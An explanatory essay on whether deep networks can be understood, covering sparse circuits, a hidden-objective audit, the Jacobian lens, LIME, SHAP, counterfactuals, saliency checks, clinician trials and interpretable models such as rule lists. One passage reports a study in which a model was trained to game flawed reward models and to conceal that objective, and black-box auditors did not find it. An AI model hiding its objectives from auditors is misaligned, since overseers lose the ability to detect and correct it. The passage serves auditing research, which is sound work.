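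A weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. The researchers could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters without losing interpretability, and they don't expect the method to produce models that compete with the best. They studied three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. They concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

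In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* went further and tried to explain single parameters. In weight-sparse models, including the one trained on code, a substantial fraction of the nonzero parameters had explanations that passed the researchers' checks. The fraction was far lower in ordinary networks. Parameters that are zero need no explanation, so people can now read much of a weight-sparse network parameter by parameter, contrary to the claim that deep networks are too large to understand. The study also supports the view that reading individual parameters tells people almost nothing about ordinary networks, which hospitals and banks are more likely to use.

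### An audit for a planted objective

Most of these experiments start with a behaviour the researchers already know about. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find a language model's hidden objective without being told what it was. The researchers had trained the model to please the automated scoring systems used in its training, even where those systems had flaws. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They also trained the model not to reveal its objective when asked.

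Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the parameters and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, conversations designed to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read the replies, as an ordinary customer can, and did not find the objective.

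Only one team was in that position, so its failure could have been bad luck. Still, the result suggests that access may matter more to an audit than the number of parameters does. The result is also weaker evidence for the value of autoencoders than one might hope, because Marks and colleagues found a strong alternative in a simple search of the training data by meaning, which requires no knowledge of the network's internals. The teams also knew that there was something to find, and it was a single objective that people had put there. An auditor of a medical model doesn't know how many problems it has, or whether it has any.

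### Reading what a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used a tool called the Jacobian lens to look only for the part of a model's activity that the model could put into words. They did not try to list everything the model represents.

A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the researchers use this method to measure how activations inside the model affect its eventual output, averaged over many contexts. They can then see which words the activations at some point in a new text make more likely, whether or not the model goes on to produce them. They call the collection of patterns found this way the J-space.

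According to Anthropic, the model uses these patterns for intermediate reasoning steps that it does not write out. Once the pattern for "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. The patterns are smaller in magnitude than much of the model's other activity, but they affect its answers. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

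This matters for the size claim because the readable part seems to carry much of the deliberate reasoning, so an auditor might learn a lot about an answer from a short list of words. But Anthropic says the J-space is not involved in most of what the model does, such as recalling simple facts and writing grammatically. A bias against some group of applicants could be in either part. If the model had learned it as a habit, like grammar, the lens might not show it.

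The title refers to a theory of how the human brain makes some information widely available, and has led to debate about machine consciousness. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) concludes that the work neither shows nor rules out subjective experience. The work's usefulness to an auditor doesn't depend on that question. Hugging Face also reproduced a small example on an open model, so the method isn't limited to Anthropic's models. Dehaene and Naccache comment on the neuroscience from outside Anthropic in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They had discussed the work with one of its researchers while it was under way, and Anthropic changed its report partly in response to their questions.

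### Can anyone reduce a complex system to its parts?

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, May 2025) is the broadest attack on this research. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that years of effort have failed to give insight into how AI systems behave because researchers mistakenly assume they can explain a network from the bottom up, by identifying small components and how they interact. They argue that complex systems generally resist this treatment, and they doubt that anyone can compress a model that fills terabytes into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They cite Google DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders as one sign of failure.

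The most careful version of the claim that networks are too large to understand is about the length of the shortest good explanation, not the number of parameters. This version is hard to refute because every circuit that researchers have fully explained so far performs a simple task, and a sceptic can always reply that diagnosis is different.

But Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend trying to understand networks, rather than accepting opaque models and looking only at results. They suggest working from the top down, looking for large-scale patterns in a network's activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty and leaving the fine detail alone, much as the ideal gas law describes a gas without tracking each molecule. The linear probes that beat autoencoders in Google DeepMind's tests fit this recommendation, and in some respects so does the Jacobian lens. The dispute is therefore mostly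 about which level of a network to study.

In a joint report published by Neuronpedia, people from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compare AI models with living organisms, whose mechanisms also arise without anyone designing them. The comparison fits Fleisher's point that people can understand something about a system too complex to follow in full. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that trained networks contain implicit explanations, which people can extract and test. If they are right, whether an explanation matches a network is a matter of fact, but a matching explanation could still be much too long for anyone to use.

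The comparison with biology supports both sides, because partial knowledge of a complex system can save lives in medicine, but confident explanations of how a drug works often fail in trials. Treating a circuit diagram as a reason to skip testing would repeat the mistake of trusting an untested explanation. The results so far support a more limited use, where testers use knowledge of the mechanism to decide where to look, as they did with the long lists.

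### Who gains the understanding?

Auditors can use all of these methods, but they need the model's activations, a lot of computing power and people who can interpret the results. In May 2025 Anthropic released tools that let anyone produce graphs for popular open-weight models, whose parameters are public (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). To study a model that a company keeps private, outsiders have to rely on the company or get its permission. Anthropic did not even publish the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. Many of the findings above come from companies studying their own products, and an outside auditor cannot repeat those experiments without the same access.

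Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has linked interpretability to decisions that lenders must legally be able to explain, such as those on mortgages. None of the experiments described here tested that use. Gao and colleagues measured the size of circuits, Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate the labels, and Marks and colleagues tested specialists. They did not ask doctors to decide whether to trust a diagnosis after seeing the active features, or rejected applicants to work out from a graph what to change. The experiments with apartment prices are a reason to run such tests before assuming the information will help.

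## Tests of explanations given for single decisions

A rejected loan applicant usually wants to know why the lender's model rejected her, and perhaps what to do about it, rather than how the whole model works. This suggests a second reply to the claim that deep networks are too large to understand, which is that people may be able to understand the reasons for one decision even if they could never understand the whole model.

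Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, accepted most of the size claim but based a proposal on this reply. They compared networks of more than ten million parameters with a working memory of about seven items, and doubted that comprehensible information about a network's internal logic can ever exist. The comparison is shaky, because Miller's seven items were chunks of any size. Unlike Hinton, who concluded that regulators should stop asking for explanations, they proposed that lenders tell applicants which facts about them, if different, would have changed the decision, without explaining the internal logic. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

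Such a statement is a counterfactual, which is one kind of post hoc explanation. Another kind, feature attribution, gives each input variable a number for its share in the output. Saliency maps similarly score the pixels of an image and show the scores as a heat map. None of these methods requires anyone to read the network's parameters, so people can apply them to networks of almost any size.

### A loan refusal with numbers

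Suppose a lender's model computes

score = income − max(0, 5 × debt − income)

with both amounts in thousands of pounds, and the lender approves scores of 30 or more. The model starts deducting points once debt exceeds a fifth of income. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000 scores 30 − (50 − 30) = 10, so the lender refuses. The formula stands in for a network that the applicant could not read.

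Near this applicant, the score rises by 2 for every extra £1,000 of income and falls by 5 for every extra £1,000 of debt. LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the scores of slightly altered cases, would report roughly those two numbers. They don't hold for everybody. Someone who earns £40,000 and owes £4,000 scores 40, and another £1,000 of debt wouldn't change her score. Babic and colleagues make this objection with two imaginary applicants, Steve and Stacey, who would receive different weights from the same model. A straight line can match a curve near one point but not everywhere, and they call the resulting explanation a rationalisation. In this example, though, LIME's numbers describe the model correctly for the person who asked, and mislead only someone who applies them too far from his case.

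SHAP uses a rule from game theory for sharing a joint cost. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with a shared taxi. Alice alone would pay $10 and Bob alone $15, but together they pay $20. If Alice books first, Bob adds $10 to the fare, and if Bob books first, Alice adds $5. Each pays the average of what they add to the fare in the two orders, which is $7.50 for Alice and $12.50 for Bob.

In SHAP, the input variables take the place of the passengers. We can compare the rejected applicant with a typical one who earns £40,000, owes £4,000 and scores 40. The two scores differ by 30 points. SHAP changes the typical applicant's figures into the rejected applicant's, one at a time and in every order:

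| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income changes first | −10 | −20 |
| Debt changes first | −20 | −10 |
| Average | −15 | −15 |

In practice, SHAP averages over many past applicants instead of using one typical case. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of input variables, since 20 variables have over a million combinations. The number of parameters affects only how long each run of the model takes.

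The applicant now knows that income and debt counted equally against him, but not how much either would have to change. A counterfactual gives that amount. He would have got the loan with an income of £40,000, which would have scored 40 − (50 − 40) = 30, or with debts of £6,000, which would have scored 30 − (30 − 30) = 30.

To find counterfactuals in a large network, Wachter and colleagues search for the altered application x′ that minimises

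λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the altered application, y′ is the score the applicant needs, and d measures how far x′ is from the real application x. The search raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. To calculate d, it divides the change in each variable by that variable's median absolute deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person is from the middle value. If the deviation is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for debt, earning £10,000 more counts as 10/10 = 1 and repaying £4,000 counts as 4/2 = 2, so the search returns the higher income. If the deviation for debt is £5,000 instead, the repayment counts as 4/5 = 0.8 and the search returns the repayment.

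Neither calculation accounts for which change is easier for the applicant, so Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals. A careless choice of the distance d can produce nonsensical results. In one of their experiments, a network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With an unadjusted distance, the search returned a counterfactual for one student with a grade average of −1.6.

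### Wrong for one case in ten

Cynthia Rudin (2018) makes the best-known objection to post hoc explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, she argues, people could use it instead of the model, so a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten, and a defendant or patient can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases. This is how Søgaard's trade-off between short and faithful summaries affects the person who receives one.

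Even an explanation that matches nearly every output may use different variables from the model. If a lender's model refuses people with large debts, and those people mostly live in certain postcodes, a formula based on postcode could predict most refusals even though the model never receives a postcode. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret formula that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history, so COMPAS may not depend on race beyond that correlation. She prefers to call such fitted models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

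Her objection is strongest against a single simple formula meant to represent a whole model. A counterfactual is a statement about the model's own outputs, so anyone who can run the model can check it. It can't be wrong about which variables the model uses, because it doesn't offer a substitute calculation. But it is incomplete, because the applicant learns two ways to get the loan and nothing about the rest of the model's formula.

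Saliency maps can leave out even more. Rudin shows a network's maps for one photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Knowing where the evidence lies doesn't help much if the same place supports both labels.

### Heat maps that survive without the network

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Other methods adjust the gradient to get a cleaner picture. Guided backpropagation, for example, discards negative values while working backwards through the layers. The pictures often look convincing, showing the outline of a bird where the photo has one.

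Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the map after each step. A map that explains the network should change a great deal once the learned parameters are gone. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

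Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which draws a coarser map from a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with GradCAM, and the maps stayed almost the same when the parameters were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines without using a trained network. A map that outlines the bird can therefore look like an explanation when it only reflects the edges in the picture.

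Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The bird was still visible in its maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the maps also record whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, and these signs became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately, which someone judging the maps by eye would have missed.

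Researchers have disputed how much the tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes depends on the task. On pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed as well as the plain gradient did. If a picture contains only one object, any map may have little else to highlight, so a failure on such pictures is weaker evidence than it first seems.

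The method remains in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer type of image network and found that the maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised the parameters. They took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. The test doesn't establish that. It rules out one serious fault, that the maps don't depend on the parameters, but a map that does depend on them can still give a poor account of the decision.

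### When an attribution is no better than a guess

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have two properties that seem desirable. They are complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the difference from the baseline, as −15 and −15 did in the loan example. They are also linear in the sense that if a model adds up separate effects, each variable's contribution depends only on its own effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that any method with both properties can fail to beat random guessing on the questions people most want answered.

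To see how this can happen, suppose the loan model also deducts 10 points for each credit card above or below three. The rejected applicant has five cards and the typical applicant has one, so both lose 20 points, and SHAP gives the cards a contribution of zero. Yet closing one card would raise his score by 10. If he had four cards, their contribution would be +10, because he would lose 10 points and the typical applicant 20. He might well conclude that more cards are better, though a fifth would lower his score.

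SHAP's arithmetic is correct in both cases. But it compares the applicant with a distant baseline, and he wants to know what would happen if he made a small change.

The theorem generalises the example. Take any two ways in which a score might respond to a variable near the applicant's own value, such as rising or falling. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a flexible class of models, such as ordinary neural networks, contains a model of each kind with exactly the same attribution. For any rule that tries to tell the two apart from the attribution alone, they prove that

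specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of recognising one kind of model, and specificity is the worst-case chance of recognising the other. A rule with 80% sensitivity can have at most 20% specificity, so it does no better than guessing "rising" 80% of the time.

Like the complexity theorems, this result covers the worst case, and networks trained on real data might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tables (including one about credit approval) and three of them image collections. They tested whether explanation methods could show if raising a variable would raise the output, which an applicant might ask, and if the output responded noticeably to the variable at all, which an auditor might ask about a watermark on an X-ray. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing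 in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, perhaps because they describe how the model behaves near the case in question. On the images, no method did much better than guessing.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated input variables. It also proves a positive result for methods that credit groups of variables. Crediting groups seems natural for images, where a watermark covers many pixels and no single pixel matters much.

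Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model, then running it many times to find out. For ten pixels of a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful response over 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided that the output doesn't change too abruptly. An auditor with a copy of the model could do this easily, but a loan applicant couldn't, because each run would require submitting another application.

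### Clinicians and a biased model

Even a faithful explanation doesn't help unless people use it well. In a trial that JAMA published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help professionals notice bad advice. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. Participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the problem.

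Everyone saw two cases without a model and six with one. For three of the six, the researchers used a model that they had biased on purpose. One such model gave a high probability of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. A random half of the participants also saw heat maps of the X-rays. Without a model, participants were right 73.0% of the time, and their accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
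| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps reduced the harm from biased advice by about 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the maps may have helped somewhat. But even a gain of 7.2 points would not make up for the 11.3-point loss.

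Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's own account of the trial, reports that the maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians were shown this warning and still followed the model. Similarly, in the apartment experiment, people who could see that a model overpriced bathrooms failed to correct for it. A better explanation method might not have helped in either case, because people did not act on the information they already had.

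There is little newer evidence from professionals. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, fewer than one in six, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not significant. Because the map always came last, a third look at the scan may have contributed to even that small increase. In another study, 97 clinicians rated GradCAM maps highly for clarity and trust, but these ratings don't show whether the maps improved decisions.

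The review's best result for explanations came from a study of 118 people without medical training. It compared counterfactual images, which show how a scan would have to differ for the model to give another answer, with LIME and a heat-map method. The counterfactual images did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction.

Researchers can easily miss the harm that biased advice does. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was correct. In such a trial, an explanation that makes people agree more with all advice, right or wrong, will improve accuracy. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested explanations more rigorously. Its researchers shuffled the reasons attached to a model's insulin doses in ten cases without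 telling the clinicians. If wrong reasons reassure clinicians as much as right ones, the clinicians aren't relying on what the reasons say.

### Contesting, correcting and trusting

In *The AI/ML Wars*, Mayo (2022) partly defends post hoc explanations against Rudin. Mayo, a philosopher of statistics who calls herself an outsider and takes no side, suggests using the methods to probe a model instead of seeking a reliable copy of it. On this view, a method is useful if it can expose a fault, and a clean result counts only if the method would probably have found the fault had it been there. SHAP's zero for credit cards fails that standard because it would have been zero whether or not the cards mattered.

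Counterfactuals have the best support as explanations for contesting a decision. If the lender's file overstates the applicant's debts by £4,000, a counterfactual shows him that correcting the error would reverse the refusal. It can also reveal unlawful grounds for a decision. In the law-school experiment, the final counterfactuals for the black students changed their race to white as well as raising their exam scores, so the network's predictions for them depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that the network ignores race, since the white students' counterfactuals left it unchanged and came from the same network. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistics are a better way to find systematic bias. A counterfactual also doesn't show whether the lender's rule is reasonable, and it may be out of date if the lender changes the model before the applicant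 has saved the money.

Attributions and saliency maps are more useful for correcting a model, provided that specialists treat them as leads to check. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of deaths in intensive care. A closer look showed that a priest's visit strongly predicted death, and a hospital's alarm shouldn't depend on that. An auditor can test such a lead by changing the variable and watching the output, so a false one wastes only some time. One case is rarely enough, though. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* warns that the variables that contribute most to a model's right answers may also contribute most to its wrong ones, and advises comparing them across many cases.

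The tests give little support for using explanations to decide whether to trust a particular output. A doctor at the bedside can't run the model 20,000 times or compare hundreds of cases, and the clinicians in Jabbour's trial trusted a biased model even when the explanations showed its faults. There is little evidence so far that adding heat maps protects a hospital's patients from bad predictions.

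## Comparisons of opaque and interpretable models on the same data

A hospital or court could avoid the trouble with post hoc explanations by using an interpretable model, which people can follow directly. But if opaque models perform better, as step 3 of the argument from size holds, a hospital that insisted on an interpretable model would miss some diseases that a network would have found. Researchers can check whether opaque models do perform better by training both kinds of model on the same data and comparing their errors on new cases.

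Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables in which each column represents something meaningful, such as age or number of previous convictions. She says that when such data is well prepared, deep networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. She allows that some high-stakes task may need a complete black box, but had not come across one.

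The opposite view owes much of its spread to a chart that shows models becoming less explainable as they become more accurate. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) included it in a 2016 call for research proposals on explainable AI. Rudin points out that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units. Drawing one from data would require choosing which methods to compare. A decision-tree method from 1984 would probably be less accurate than a deep network from 2018, but the difference could reflect 34 years of research rather than a tradeoff between accuracy and explainability.

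Rudin also objects to comparing models on a fixed dataset. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from repair tickets, inspections and cable records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the methods' performance differed by at most 1%. Her team gained much more by using the models' results to find and correct mistakes in the data. Its most accurate models used only a few meaningful variables. This is one project, described by a leading advocate of interpretable models. A team could also use an interpretable model to find the mistakes and then train an opaque one on the corrected data.

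### Predicting who will be arrested again

COMPAS, the secret formula for predicting reoffending, draws on a survey of more than 130 items. Rudin compares it with a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
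3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Two invented defendants show how the rules work. Liam is 19 and has no record, so rule 1 predicts that police will arrest him. Owen is 24 and has three prior offences. He is too old for the first two rules and one offence short of the third, so the list predicts no arrest. Liam's lawyer has more specific grounds for a challenge than COMPAS would provide, because the list shows that only his age and sex count against him. The lawyer can add that a 19-year-old woman with no record would get the opposite prediction.

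The list looks like something a person made up, but CORELS searches for the list that minimises

share of defendants misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best possible list of rules is hard in the worst case, like the searches for explanations that Barceló and colleagues studied, but CORELS found it for the Broward data in under a minute.

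Rudin reports that COMPAS and the rule list have similar rates of each type of error. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published percentages for some other simple models on data from the same county:

| Predictor | Information used | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | Survey of 137 items | 65.4% |
| Logistic regression | Seven items | 66.6% |
| Logistic regression | Age and number of previous convictions | 66.8% |
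| Nonlinear support vector machine | Seven items | 65.2% |

Using a support vector machine, a standard method that can draw a curved boundary between two groups, didn't improve accuracy. Dressel and Farid also paid people online to read short descriptions of defendants and predict who would reoffend. On a sample of 1,000 defendants, the majority vote was right 67.0% of the time and COMPAS 65.2%. The vendor of COMPAS later said that the risk score uses only six of the 137 items, which is hard for outsiders to check while the formula is secret.

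About 45% of the defendants in the data reoffended within two years, so predicting "no" for everyone would be right about 55% of the time. None of these predictors is much better than that. Whether someone is arrested again depends on many things that no table records, and when the data contain so little information, a complex model can be only slightly more accurate than a simple one.

The comparison with COMPAS is also weaker evidence about deep networks than people often assume. Experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and Rudin says that its documentation suggests the model would be interpretable if the vendor published it, so it is opaque because it is secret, not because it is large. The comparison with the support vector machine is slightly better evidence. Rudin also cites two studies in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predicted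 reoffending about equally well across many types of crime and several definitions of reoffending.

### Why a simple model is often among the best

The statistician Leo Breiman named the effect behind these near-ties after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set for a dataset contains every model f, from some large collection, that does almost as well as the best one:

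error(f) ≤ error(best) + θ

where θ is the loss of accuracy that we are willing to accept. If θ is two percentage points, all four predictors in the table above belong to the same set.

Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and Ronald Parr study how large this set is in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), which appeared in a revised version in 2022. They define the Rashomon ratio as the share of all models in the collection that belong to the set. If the ratio is high, they argue, at least one of the good models is probably simple. In one version of the argument, the simple models are like a random sample from the whole collection. If the ratio is r and there are m simple models, the chance that at least one of them is good is about

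1 − (1 − r)ᵐ

With 500 simple models and a ratio of 1%, the chance is 99.3%. With a ratio of one in a million, it is 0.05%.

Simple models are not a random sample, and every short rule list could fail on the same cases. A second version of the argument replaces this assumption with two others: every complex model has a simple one close to it, and the set of good models is wide enough to include some of these simple models. This version can fail too. For example, no weighted sum comes close to Søgaard's small tree for red cylinders and blue boxes. So anyone arguing that a simple model exists has to specify which kind of simple model they mean.

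Nobody can list all the models in a large collection, so Semenova and colleagues suggest an easy check in which developers run several very different methods on the data. If the methods all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set (the models that perform nearly as well as the best one) is probably large, and looking for a simple model is probably worth the effort.

The amount of data matters as well. A formula in Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, shows why. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in a finite collection F satisfies

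true error ≤ training error + √((ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where |F| is the number of models in the collection and n is the number of training cases. With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the added term is 7 percentage points for a collection of 1,000 models and 34 points for a collection of 10¹⁰⁰. With 100,000 cases, the larger collection adds only 3.4 points. A developer with few cases therefore has a reason to choose from a small collection, and one with many cases can afford a large one. Deep networks usually do far better on new cases than this sort of formula guarantees, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

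*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) gives another reason to expect large Rashomon sets, which is that many outcomes depend partly on chance. This noise makes complex models fit accidents in the training data, so developers who check their models on held-out cases tend to move to simpler collections, where a larger share of the models are good. The researchers measured this share for decision trees and linear models on 19 datasets and found that it fell as the models became more complex. Reoffending, loan default and many medical outcomes are noisy. Labels on photographs of easily recognized objects have very little noise, so the argument gives much less reason to expect a simple model for images.

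Even where the argument works, the difference in accuracy that θ allows can matter. A difference of two percentage points means 200 more errors across 10,000 patients. Models in a Rashomon set can also make the same number of errors overall but disagree about individuals, so the prediction for Owen could change if the court switched to another equally accurate model.

### Additive models on tables of data

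Rule lists are the most readable models, but many recent comparisons use generalised additive models, which can follow more complicated patterns. An additive model gives each input variable its own curve and adds up the heights:

score = f₁(age) + f₂(income) + f₃(number of credit cards) + …

An additive model can exactly represent the rule used by the lender described earlier, which deducted 10 points for each credit card above or below three, as a curve that peaks at three cards. An applicant with five cards, whose SHAP value was zero, could see from the curve that closing one would raise their score.

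A single curve can't represent how the lender treats debt, because the effect depends on income. Raising debt from £4,000 to £10,000 lowers an applicant's score by 20 points if he earns £30,000 but by only 10 if he earns £40,000. Some newer additive models therefore include a few pairs of variables, each displayed as a coloured grid. People can still read the grids one at a time, but every added pair makes the whole model harder to understand.

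Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 public datasets. They did 68,500 runs, trying many settings for every model so that none lost merely because it was badly tuned. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data. An earlier comparison by largely the same group also found additive models competitive. It used five additive models, six common models and twelve datasets, and is summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

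Even if there is "no strict trade-off", interpretable models may still perform worse on particular datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls the larger comparison strong evidence against the presumed trade-off, but notes that such comparisons tend to report results for a whole collection of datasets without studying how performance varies with the properties of the data. An average over 20 other datasets gives a hospital only an initial expectation of how the models will perform on its own data, before it tests them.

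A loss of accuracy that sounds small can also be large in practice. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Hand measured this as the share of the possible improvement over a trivial rule that a simple model achieves. If the trivial rule is wrong 45% of the time and the best model 5%, a simple model that achieves 90% of the improvement is wrong 45 − 0.9 × 40 = 9% of the time, nearly twice as often as the best model.

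These benchmarks also rest on the assumption that people can understand additive models. Andrew Bell and colleagues tested that kind of assumption in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). For two public-policy problems, they measured how accurate the models were and how well people understood them, for instance whether people could predict a model's output or name its most important variable. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and understanding, but people understood black-box models with explanations about as well as supposedly interpretable ones. They suggest this is partly because extra information about a model can confuse people. The apartment experiment is consistent with this, since the people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at predicting the model's output. An additive model lets people check the calculation, but its developer still has to test whether users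 understand it.

### A pretrained network for tables

For a long time, ensembles of decision trees usually did better than neural networks on tables. TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues presented in *Nature* in January 2025, is a serious challenge to the view that tables don't need deep networks. It is a transformer, the type of network used for language models, and its developers trained it on millions of artificial datasets. A user gives it a whole table of past cases and a new case, and it returns a prediction without further training.

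On datasets of up to 10,000 rows and 500 variables, TabPFN outperformed the leading tree methods, even when those methods had been tuned for hours. With default settings, TabPFN scored 0.939 on the classification datasets, and CatBoost, the strongest standard method, scored 0.752.

Normalising the scores enlarges that gap, because the best method on each dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If three methods had raw scores of 0.810, 0.805 and 0.790, their normalised scores would be 1, 0.75 and 0, so a difference of 0.005 between the top two would become 0.25. The result shows that TabPFN often wins, but it is weak evidence of how many more patients TabPFN would diagnose correctly. The other methods were mainly tree ensembles, linear models, support vector machines and ordinary neural networks, so the result doesn't show how far ahead TabPFN would be of a well-built additive model.

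A successor, TabPFN-2.5, extended the method to 50,000 rows and 2,000 variables in November 2025. Its developers also offer a tool that trains a smaller network or a tree ensemble to imitate it, and they say the imitation keeps most of the accuracy. These imitations are faster but still not readable. However, if much smaller models can reproduce most of what TabPFN does with a particular table, the pattern in that table can be described with far fewer numbers than TabPFN has parameters.

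TabPFN is also harder to inspect. A bank that trains a logistic regression gets a formula it can print. TabPFN produces no separate formula for the bank's data, because every prediction depends on the pretrained parameters and the whole table of past customers.

Rudin accepts using opaque models to find out what accuracy is possible, and TabPFN is well suited to that. If an additive model comes within a tenth of a point of TabPFN, a bank gains almost no accuracy from the opaque model. If the gap is five points, the bank at least knows how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable one. One of Rudin's policy proposals would make organisations that introduce black boxes report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which could be done without settling the general dispute.

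### Images, and a simpler mammography network

The case for opaque models is much stronger for images. Rudin and Carlson, who think that most methods perform similarly in many fields, name computer vision as the field where deep learning leads. They describe a logistic regression that tells handwritten zeros from ones by giving each pixel one weight. This works because a one usually has ink in the middle of the picture and a zero has it at the sides. In an ordinary photograph, a bird can be anywhere, so no single pixel always shows its beak. Classifying such photographs requires first turning the pixels into meaningful variables, and deep networks do that far better than any other method.

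Mirai is a deep network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from her mammograms. In 2024, Jon Donnelly and colleagues (including Rudin) described AsymMirai in the journal *Radiology*. AsymMirai keeps Mirai's early layers, which turn each image into a grid of learned features, and replaces the rest with a simpler comparison of matching regions of the left and right breasts. It bases the risk on the largest differences. A radiologist can see which region produced the score.

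The researchers tested both models on mammograms from a US collection covering more than 80,000 patients. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who developed cancer than to one who did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Prediction | Mirai | AsymMirai |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer within one year | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Cancer within five years | 0.71 | 0.66 |

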